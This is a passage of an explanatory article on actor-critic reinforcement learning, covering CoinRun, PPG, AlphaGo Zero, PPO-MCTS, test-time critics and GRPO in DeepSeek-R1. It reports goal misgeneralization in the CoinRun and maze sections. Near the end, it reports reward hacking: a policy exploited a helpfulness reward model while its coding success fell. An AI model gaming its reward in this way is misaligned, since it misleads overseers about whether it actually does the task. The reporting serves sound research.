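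The permeable wall is thus weak evidence that the policy failed to learn something it had been taught, but good evidence that the policy does not choose by the critic's values, because it left the highest-rated position every time. The policy could have learned to move right from the critic's rising values or from the rewards. The paper reports only one value of λ, and repeating the experiment at λ = 1 with a separate critic would help to decide between these explanations.

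The actor and critic in this experiment shared one large convolutional network, which turned the image into features, and each had its own final layers on top. The policy therefore had access to whatever features the critic used to recognise the end of a level. An outside observer could have computed the value estimate from those features, but the policy did not follow it.

### Levels that separate the coin from the wall

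When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably in the test, and more randomisation helped further. The reward function did not change. In the other 98 percent of levels, a policy of heading for the coin earned the same reward as one of heading for the end, so only the altered levels could reward the two policies differently.

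The 2 percent figure is specific to CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels that separate the real goal from the proxy in three maze games. In two of them, ordinary PPO training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent, while in the third about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. They also prove that including a small share of these levels may not be sufficient. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the share is α, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average score, so training that stops within α of the best possible score can end with that policy.

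One remedy is a program that selects training levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable score. These tend to be levels where the two goals require different behavior. In a maze where the cheese usually lay in one corner, this method taught the agents to look for the cheese even when only 1 percent of the generated levels had it elsewhere. The method worked badly in a game where the program could not estimate the best achievable score well.

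A policy can also acquire preferences that the reward function did not specify. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents with PPO to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Some had one target, and others had a second target in a later stage of training. Each training maze contained only one object. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

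The agents generally preferred objects with the training target's shape to objects with its colour, and they kept some preference for an early target's features after training on a later one. In one of the mazes of Langosco and colleagues, however, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. An outsider can infer a consistent ranking of objects from such policies, but this ranking is not the training standard, because training never rewarded choosing one of those objects over another.

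### Measuring what separate actors and critics encode

The CoinRun test compared the outputs of an actor and a critic. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured the information inside the actor and critic networks. They trained Procgen agents on 200 levels per game. Each agent used encoder layers to turn an image into a list of numbers called a representation. The actor and critic shared an encoder in some agents and had separate ones in others.

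Their measure is mutual information, which expresses how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If X and Y are unrelated, their mutual information is zero. If a representation always reveals which of two equally likely levels the agent is in, it shares one bit of information with the level's identity. The researchers estimated four mutual information quantities from 4,096 time steps recorded at the end of training. Z is the representation of one image, and Z′ is the representation of the next.

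| Quantity | A high value means that the representation reveals | Separate actor, compared with shared encoder | Separate critic, compared with shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level information, I(Z; L) | Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value information, I(Z; V) | How much discounted reward the agent went on to collect | +37% | +41% |
| Action information, I((Z, Z′); A) | Which action came between two successive images | +23% | −48% |
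| Successor information, I(Z; Z′) | Whether two images came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

These figures are for PPO. They are relative changes, so +37 percent and +41 percent do not mean that the actor and critic contained similar total amounts of value information.

A critic can predict value more accurately if it identifies the level. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of the game Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes. The best first move is the same in both, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the starting values are 9.76 and 9.51. The layout of the opening scene is no guide to this difference, so a network can predict it only by recognising the level, for instance from its black or blue background.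 An actor that shares the critic's encoder may then start to rely on the background, which is misleading in new levels. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between an agent's scores on training levels and on the full range of levels, and this limit rises with the amount of information the actor encodes about which level it is in.

### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary assembly line. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. Levels differ in the specifications, number and order of the parts. A correct decision earns more reward than a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

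Suppose a level has 20 parts, each with a one in four chance of being defective, and the agent earns 1 point for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. The best policy judges every part correctly. The actor's encoder has to examine each part, but can then discard everything except the verdict, accept or reject. The researchers define an optimal representation as the smallest one that still allows the best possible performance, so the actor's has just these two states. The critic's is the number of parts left, because a perfect inspector will earn one point for each.

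The actor's two states contain as much action information as possible, since the verdict determines the action. They contain no successor information, because whether one part is defective is unrelated to whether the next one is. They also contain no value information, because the verdict is unrelated to the number of parts left. A little level information may remain if some levels have more defective parts than others.

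The critic's countdown has the opposite properties. A count of 20 is always followed by 19, so successive states are closely related, and a count of 20 rules out every shorter level. But the count does not indicate whether the current part is defective. The best policy that received only the count would reject every part until the last four, accept those, and average about 6 points out of 20.

In this example, a policy meets the evaluation standard perfectly, although nobody could recover a value estimate from its representation. Like the ideal actor, the measured actors have more action information and less level and successor information than a shared encoder. But their value information rose by 37 percent, even though the ideal actor needs none and the separate actor was never trained to predict value.

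### Why value information does not show use

Part of the explanation is that the game's images contained more value information, even before any network processed them, when the actor and critic were separate. Garcin and colleagues measured this and also calculated how much of that information reached the actor's representation. The share was 89.3 percent with a shared encoder and 90.1 percent with a separate one, a difference well within the measurement error. The separate actor's policy was visiting situations in which the image contained more information about future reward, but the actor was no better at extracting it.

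The actor may carry this information without evaluating anything. A platform-game policy has to detect walls, gaps and enemies to move, and the same features help predict whether it will soon score or die. A small network trained to read value from the representation may succeed because of these features alone. Mutual information is a statistical association, so it can support the claim that value information is recoverable, but not that the actor uses it. Testing for use would require altering the value estimate and checking whether the policy's choices change accordingly, which Garcin and colleagues did not attempt. The CoinRun agent shows why such a test is necessary, since its shared features contained a value estimate that its actions contradicted.

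### How a critic affects what the policy experiences

The policy decides which situations it visits, so something in training must have led it to images with more value information. Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic biases the policy towards data that help the critic learn. Their comparison of shared and separate encoders is not enough to establish this, because the two versions also differed in other ways. The actor and critic each made three passes over each batch of data in the shared version, while the actor made one pass and the critic nine in the separate version. The separate agents also scored better, which could itself have changed the data, since a better player sees different parts of a game.

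Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment in which the researchers added a training objective to the separate critic alone, to make its representation reflect differences in value between situations. This usually increased the value information in the images that the policy encountered. The two networks shared no weights, so the critic could only have influenced the policy through the advantages. The added objective generally made the agents perform worse.

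The paper attributes this influence to the critic's role as a baseline. But the agents trained with λ = 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.999, as in CoinRun, so the critic's predictions also substituted for rewards many steps ahead. Errors in those predictions could have drawn the policy towards particular situations directly.

A baseline can also affect exploration, even though it leaves the expected update unchanged. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Beyond variance reduction* with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. If the policy tries the action worth 0.7 and the baseline is 0.5, the result is above the baseline, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat that action. If the baseline is 0.9, the policy becomes more likely to try something else. Because each update affects what the policy tries next, the baseline can determine where the policy ends up after many updates,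 as well as how quickly it gets there.

The researchers tested two baselines that produced equally noisy updates, set half a point above and half a point below the least noisy one. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger changes after improbable actions. With the lower baseline, some runs settled quickly on the action worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. All runs also reached it when the baseline was the policy's true average reward, which a good critic predicts. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this by proving that a value baseline can ensure that the natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

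A baseline is the same for every action in a situation. It affects how readily the policy commits to whatever it has tried, but does not pass on the critic's judgement of particular actions.

The influence is more direct in methods that train the policy to raise the critic's score. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) shrank the actor in one such method, Soft Actor-Critic, to as little as 1 percent of its usual number of weights. The agents performed worse, and their critics set values too low. Full-sized actors trained on data from the small ones also performed worse, so poor data explained at least part of the loss. The standard algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower score. Using the average or the higher score instead greatly improved the small actors, in some cases beyond a full-sized actor under the standard rule. A small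 actor can therefore depend heavily on its critic during training.

### Phasic policy gradient: value information added on purpose

Some methods deliberately train the actor's network to predict value. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, wanted the policy to benefit from the features that value prediction produces, but without the interference that occurs when one network learns both tasks at once. Their method, PPG, alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains a policy network and a separate value network. After 32 rounds of this, an auxiliary phase trains the policy network on the stored data to minimise

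½ E[ (V_aux(s) − V_target)² ] + β · E[ KL(π_old(· | s), π(· | s)) ]

V_aux is the output of an extra value head attached to the policy network, and V_target is the estimate of future reward calculated in the policy phase. The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved since the start of the auxiliary phase, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The network's features therefore change to predict reward better while its behaviour stays nearly the same. The extra head is "used purely to train representations for the policy" and is not used to calculate advantages.

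After an auxiliary phase, more information about value should be recoverable from the policy network than before, although its choices barely change. The method is designed to let later policy phases build on the new features, and PPG learned faster than a carefully tuned PPO in nearly every Procgen game. The policy may come to rely on a feature that helps predict value, such as the distance to an obstacle, rather than on the value estimate itself.

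The deployed policy keeps the features produced by the auxiliary phase, and Garcin and colleagues measured how much information those features contain. A separately trained PPG actor retained 94 percent of the value information in its images, compared with 90 percent for PPO, a difference too small to mean much. It also retained 76 percent of the level information, compared with 52 percent for PPO. The actors in a PPG variant from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had similar figures. The extra training updates accounted for most of the increase in level information. Performance and value information rose only when those updates used large and varied batches, which suggests that the policy benefits from features that hold across levels, whether or not they concern value.

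Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing features between the policy and critic was critical for PPO in Procgen, whereas Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters. The amount of critic training likely helps explain the difference. Cobbe and colleagues found that about one pass over the data is enough for the policy but that the value function benefits from more, and Garcin and colleagues trained their separate critic for nine passes.

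Other designs change what the policy network has to predict, or keep value training out of it. Raileanu and Fergus train the policy network to predict advantages instead of values, because an action's advantage depends less on the length of the level. The network then produces an explicit estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice, which is closer to an evaluation standard than a forecast of total reward is. But this estimate is a separate output that the policy does not use to select actions. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a critic that takes the policy's memory as input but whose errors do not alter that memory during training. Only policy updates shape the memory, so any value information in it must have arisen without training on value prediction.

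## Go and text generation with and without the value network

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which chose its moves without using its critic, programs for board games usually look several moves ahead and use a value network to judge the positions they reach. Researchers can compare how well such a program plays in full with how well it plays when the policy network chooses moves alone. The difference reflects both what the policy lacks on its own and the benefit of using more computation on each move.

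### How search trains AlphaGo Zero's policy

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network with two outputs. One gives a probability for each move, and the other, the value, predicts who will win from the current position.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores the policy's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a) and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions reached through that move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

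Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The Q term directs the search to moves that have led to good positions, and the U term to moves that the policy rates as probable but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program includes the result in the average for every move on the path. After 1,600 simulations, the number used in training, the program converts the visit counts into search probabilities and draws its move from them.

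The search probabilities π and the winner of the game z then train the network, by minimising

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term moves the value v towards the actual result. The second moves the policy's probabilities p towards the search probabilities, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small. Suppose the policy gives one move a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, but the search visits the first move 400 times and the second move 1,200 times. The training targets are 0.25 and 0.75, so training makes the second move more probable.

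The policy therefore learns by imitating a better player, which is the policy itself combined with the value estimate and the search. Errors in the value estimate can pass into the policy, as they can with MPO, the tokamak controller's algorithm.

### A gap of 2,130 rating points

The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the raw network, which played its most probable move, reached 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75 percent of games. If the scale holds over such a wide range, the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

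Even without search, the raw network played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament.

The raw player's network still had a value output that could be read at any time, but the player did not use it to choose moves. The value output evaluates only the position the network receives, so a program that uses it to compare moves has to simulate each move and run the network again. Some of the 2,130-point Elo gap must therefore come from the extra passes. The paper reports no version of AlphaGo Zero that searched without value estimates, so its results cannot show how much of the gap comes from the extra passes and how much from the value estimates.

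### Separating search from the value estimate

The program's predecessor, AlphaGo, allows a cleaner comparison. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, gave it both a value network and rollouts to evaluate positions. In a rollout, a fast, weak policy plays the game to the end and the rules determine the winner. A search that uses only rollouts needs no learned evaluator.

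The AlphaGo team tested the program with the value network alone, rollouts alone and an equal mixture of the two, at about five seconds per move. The mixture won at least 95 percent of its games against the other variants. Since the rollout version had the same time per move, the mixture's lead over it is good evidence that the value network contributed something beyond extra computation. The value network was also nearly as accurate as rollouts by AlphaGo's strongest policy while using 15,000 times less computation, so part of its contribution is to make deeper search practical.

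In chess, researchers have tested the opposite case, a value network with almost no search. A value network can choose moves if a program scores the position after every legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions each of AlphaZero, a later program built on the same method, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

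| Version | AlphaZero, Elo | AlphaZero, puzzles solved | Leela, Elo | Leela, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Both, with 400 search simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

In both programs, the value network played better than the policy. The policy had evidently not learned everything that a one-move lookahead with the value network could add. The comparison is not quite fair, because scoring the roughly 30 legal moves in a chess position takes about 30 passes through the network instead of one. The full search accounts for most of the remaining difference, but it also uses the value estimates. Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training and inputs make it hard to compare one engine with another, so comparisons between versions of the same engine are safer.

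Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found many positions in which AlphaZero's policy and value predictions contradict each other. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives an example in which the policy picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss. It also reports that AlphaZero played much worse without search, and attributes this to the policy only having to be good enough for the search to correct it. AlphaGo gives some support to this view, because its search worked better with a policy trained on human moves than with a stronger one trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest that the human moves gave the search a more varied set of candidates.

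The size of the gap depends on the network and its training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* used a modified training method to obtain a significantly stronger policy for play without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, a recent Leela network, plays at grandmaster level using only its policy.

Ruoss and colleagues measured how well a network that does not search can reproduce the evaluations of a program that does. They trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on moves scored by the chess engine Stockfish. The largest reached a tournament rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the scores. This network scores every legal move and plays the best, so it still relies on an explicit evaluation during play.

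"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" also reports results for smaller networks trained to output Stockfish's best move directly, without scores. These solved 65.7 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for networks trained on the scores. Most of that difference came from the amount of data, since a position supplies one best move but about 30 scores. A policy trained only on an evaluator's choices may therefore need many more positions to become equally good.

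### PPO-MCTS: keeping the critic of a text generator

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the critic after a language model's PPO training and used it to guide a tree search over possible continuations of a text, a method they call PPO-MCTS. A PPO critic suits this search because, unlike most reward models, it has been trained on unfinished text.

To choose one token, the method runs a number of simulations, 50 in the main sentiment experiment. A simulation begins with selection. From the text so far, the procedure repeatedly follows the token with the highest

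Q(s, a) + c · π(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s′))

where s′ is the text after adding token a, π is the policy's probability, N counts visits and c sets the weight on exploration. Suppose the search has visited a text nine times. One continuation has a policy probability of 0.6, six visits and an average value of 0.2, and another has a probability of 0.1, two visits and an average value of 0.7. With c = 1, their totals are 0.46 and 0.80, so the next simulation follows the second, although the policy prefers the first.

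The next step is expansion. When the procedure reaches a text it has not examined, it uses the policy to compute the probability of each possible next token and adds a branch for each of the most probable tokens.

In the evaluation step, the critic predicts the total reward still to come if the policy continues from this text. The procedure also gives every new branch this prediction as its starting Q. Standard tree search starts Q at zero, but a PPO critic's predictions can be in the tens, so the first branches tried would score far above the rest and the search would hardly explore. Starting Q at zero lowered the best success rate in the sentiment task by 7 points.

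The last step is backup, which updates every token on the path:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ V̄(s′)

V̄(s′) is the average value of the branches below s′, weighted by visits, and r includes PPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model. The exact calculation therefore requires the reference model as well as the critic. It also requires the reward model's score for finished texts, but in these experiments Liu and colleagues used the critic's output instead. After all the simulations, the procedure chooses the token according to the visit counts.

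### Gains on four tasks

The first task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone, or the reverse. The policy was GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, and an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Ordinary sampling from the policy produced the requested sentiment 52.4 percent of the time for positive continuations and 65.3 percent for negative ones. PPO-MCTS raised these rates to 86.7 and 91.1 percent. Human judges also found the PPO-MCTS text closer to the requested sentiment, but they more often rated the ordinarily sampled text better suited to the prompt.

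On the second task, avoiding toxic language, the average toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations fell from 0.188 to 0.124. The other gains were small. A model that writes background facts for a question-answering system raised that system's accuracy from 58.7 to 59.1 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and the win rate in human comparisons rose by 5 points.

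Liu and colleagues compared several alternatives for writing positive continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Method | Positive continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Reranking finished samples with the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Reranking finished samples with the reward model | 72.2% | 3.58 |
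| Critic scores each candidate token, without tree search | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward model as evaluator | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic (PPO-MCTS) | 86.7% | 3.42 |
| Policy alone, after 4 times more PPO training | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| Policy alone, after 9 times more PPO training | 86.3% | 4.12 |
| PPO-MCTS, after 4 times more PPO training | 96.2% | 3.72 |

The critic did not help in choosing among finished texts, because PPO trains it to predict the reward still to come, and none remains once a text is complete. Reranking with the reward model worked better, but it can only choose from what the policy happens to write. A tree search can intervene at every token and steer the policy into continuations it would rarely have started.

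### What the gain does and does not show

PPO-MCTS improved on the policy by 34 points in this task, but not all of that gain came from the critic. Liu and colleagues also ran the search with one simulation and one candidate token at each step. With only one candidate, the critic cannot affect the choice, and the output is always the policy's most probable token. This succeeded in 64.1 percent of cases, so about 12 of the 34 points may come from avoiding random choices.

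The rest of the gain grew with computation. The success rate was 79.0 percent with ten simulations and ten candidates, and 86.7 percent with 50 of each. By a simple estimate, a search with 50 simulations takes 100 times as long as ordinary decoding, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the time. The main experiments also flattened the policy's probabilities inside the search, which made it try tokens the policy rated unlikely. In a smaller search, this change alone raised the success rate from 67.3 to 84.2 percent.

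With the same type of search, using the critic instead of the reward model improved the result by about 6 points. Search guided by either evaluator did much better than the policy alone, so the policy's choices did not reflect everything the evaluators could contribute. The policy may still have contained some of this information, since a language model, like the CoinRun agent, could contain a value estimate that its choices do not fully reflect.

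With nine times more PPO training, the policy came within half a point of the version that used search, although its text was less fluent. Training had moved some of the critic's contribution into the policy, but adding search to the longer-trained policies still raised their success rate to 96.2 percent.

### Test-time critics in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues recommended that developers save their critics. Many newer training methods produce no critic, so developers often train one specifically for use at test time, when the finished model answers.

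Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, did this for code-writing models. They trained the policy with a version of GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic. They then trained a separate value model to predict, from a partly written program, the share of tests the finished program would pass. At test time, the value model guided a tree search that added one line of code at a time. The figures below are average scores on six programming benchmarks, with 100 samples for each search.

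| Model | Original policy | Original policy with search | Trained policy | Trained policy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.503 | 0.615 | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.563 | 0.652 | 0.630 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.493 | 0.576 | 0.529 | 0.584 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-6.7B | 0.486 | 0.569 | 0.531 | 0.583 |

For every model, value-guided search added less after training than before it. With Qwen3-8B, the gain fell from 0.112 to 0.034. This is consistent with training and search providing some of the same improvement, although a stronger policy also leaves fewer problems for search to solve. The choice of evaluator also mattered. On the original Qwen3-8B policy, a tree search guided by a reward model for complete programs scored only 0.538. But that reward model was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of evaluator type.

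*GrammarRL* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by using the same signal either only in training or only at test time. The task is to produce output that follows a formal grammar, and the signal is the probability that the reference model assigns to the original input when given the output. On long abstracts, the signal was good at picking the best of several candidates, and a policy trained on it recovered part of that benefit without any selection. On another task, Gloss, the trained policy scored about 0.55, while ordinary decoding scored 0.339 and no sampling method improved on it meaningfully. An evaluator can therefore be more useful in training than at test time, and a comparison that only adds search to a finished policy would not show this.

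Critics can also save computation. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic together with a code-writing policy and keeps both. The critic writes a short critique of each candidate program and estimates how likely the program is to pass its tests. The system then runs only the most promising candidates and, if all of them fail, returns the critiques to the policy for another attempt. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses a critic to choose among up to eight attempts by a coding agent, or to stop as soon as one attempt scores high enough. Its evaluation includes only problems on which some attempts succeed and others fail, since selection cannot help on the rest, so the gains on a full set of problems would be smaller.

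Robots have less time to search, so their critics usually compare a few short sequences of movements. *RynnValue* (2026) describes a value model that ranks four possible futures, each made up of a generated video and its matching actions. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen version of π0.5, a robot model that turns camera images and instructions into actions. A critic with fewer than a million parameters predicts which of two sampled actions is more likely to lead to success, and the robot carries out that one.

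In four simulated tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 78.8 percent of attempts, a random choice between two samples in 77.5 percent, and the critic's choice in 82.3 percent. A random pick from two independent samples has the same distribution as a single sample, so the 1.3-point difference between the first two is noise, and the critic's lead is only about three times as large. The results were stronger on a real robot arm, where success rose from 44.7 to 67.3 percent over 150 attempts with each method. The clearest gain was in placing a soft toy on a plate, from 64 to 94 percent. A second sample alone cannot explain these gains, because it helps only if something picks the better one.

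The robot critic, however, had information that the policy was never trained on. The policy learned from human demonstrations, while the critic learned from the policy's later successes and failures. The critic's contribution therefore doesn't show what the policy failed to absorb from an evaluator during training. The critic's contribution in PPO-MCTS is better evidence of what is lost when a policy's evaluator is removed, because the same rewards had trained both networks.

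## DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained with no critic

Liu and colleagues could guide their search with a critic because PPO had already trained one. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained it without a critic. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question instead of predicting how well each will score. If a model trained this way contains an estimate of its own success, that estimate can't be left over from a critic.

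### A group average in place of a prediction

GRPO comes from an earlier DeepSeek project, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *DeepSeekMath*. For each question, the policy writes a group of G responses and an evaluator gives each one a score r. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Every token in the response receives the same advantage. The rest of the update is close to PPO, including the limit on the probability ratio.

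Suppose the policy writes eight responses. Two are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two correct responses, including any mistaken steps before the right answer.

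If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. All eight advantages are then zero, so the policy learns nothing from the evaluator's verdicts.

The mean includes the response's own score, so it is not quite a baseline fixed in advance. Before the division by the standard deviation, this shrinks the expected update in a group of eight to seven eighths of its size without changing its direction. The division matters more to anyone trying to recover the reward later. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 110 and 10.

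### The evaluator is still there

"Critic-free" training has no model that predicts the reward, but something still has to supply the reward. Shao and colleagues trained a neural reward model for this purpose and had it score 64 responses to each question. In one variant, they also kept retraining the reward model as the policy improved. Their critic-free system raised the policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

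During R1's training, the policy wrote the attempts, and separate programs and reward models scored them. The only estimate was the group's average score, which replaced the critic's prediction. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) confuses writing attempts with scoring them when it reports that R1 "scored its own attempts using estimates".

Attempts to reproduce R1 also show that the evaluator and the critic can be chosen independently. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), TinyZero used PPO, Logic-RL used REINFORCE++, and Mini-R1 used GRPO. All three rewarded accuracy and format.

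### Why DeepSeek left out the critic

R1 was trained without a critic partly to save memory. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, and R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Critics also predict badly on long reasoning. The paper's journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), notes in its supplement that a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a half-finished response is a poor guide to the final score.

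The team compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, a common default, but nearly matched it at λ = 1. This is expected, since at λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, like GRPO's group average. The comparison is a good argument against bootstrapping from a poor critic, but not against critics in general, and other researchers have since tried to make critics work for long reasoning.

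DeepSeek also tried other uses of learned evaluators. In one, a value model guided a tree search, and the answers it found were used to train both the policy and the value model, roughly as in AlphaGo Zero. Searching with a pre-trained value model improved answers at inference, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the policy. The team attributes this to the huge number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a value model precise enough to judge them. It also tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. These helped rank finished responses, but their benefits in large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

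### Variants that change the normalisation

Dividing by the standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others. When half the responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles each advantage. When one in eight or seven in eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples each advantage. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain influence for a reason unrelated to the evaluator. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes this bias by leaving out the division. In the group with two correct responses, the advantages are then +0.75 and −0.25.

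Another popular variant, DAPO, changes how response length affects training. The original method first averages over the tokens in each response, so a token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a 100-token one. DAPO weights all tokens in a group equally. As *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) explains, it also keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response, since the others provide no training signal, and it lets improbable tokens gain probability faster.

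*Reasoning Curriculum* and *AgentMath* also drop the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which leaves correctness as nearly the whole standard. The original normalisation is still used, for instance in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which takes its rewards from a rule-based verifier. These variants change how strongly each verdict affects the policy, but not which evaluator gives it.

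### What scored R1's outputs

Guo and colleagues first trained a separate model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had learned only to predict text. For each question, R1-Zero generated 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with a reference answer or, for code, ran it against test cases. A separate rule tested whether the reasoning was between the required tags. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

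R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 in further stages, using more kinds of evaluator.

| Stage | What judged the outputs |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from the base model | Answer matching, code tests and a format check |
| R1: first fine-tuning, on thousands of examples | Filters for correct answers and readable text, then human checks |
| R1: first reinforcement learning | Rule-based checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language |
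| R1: second fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples | Rule-based checks, DeepSeek-V3 comparing some answers with a reference, readability filters, and human checks on some data |
| R1: second reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps | Rule-based checks and the language reward; in the last 400 steps, also reward models for helpfulness and safety |

The helpfulness reward model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses ranked by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, following written instructions to prefer helpful, relevant and concise answers. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user reads, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning too.

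The team avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit the models' errors. This happened in one run with the helpfulness model, where the reward kept rising while the policy's success on programming problems fell. The team therefore used the reward models only in the last 400 training steps.

### What the released model contains

The released R1 model is the policy alone, without the reference answers, test cases or two reward models used in training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists what DeepSeek published: the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, six smaller models, code for running them, usage guidelines and a data sample.

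The second fine-tuning started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, not from the model produced by the first round of reinforcement learning. The first round therefore affected the released model only through the text its model generated, after filters had removed wrong and unreadable responses.

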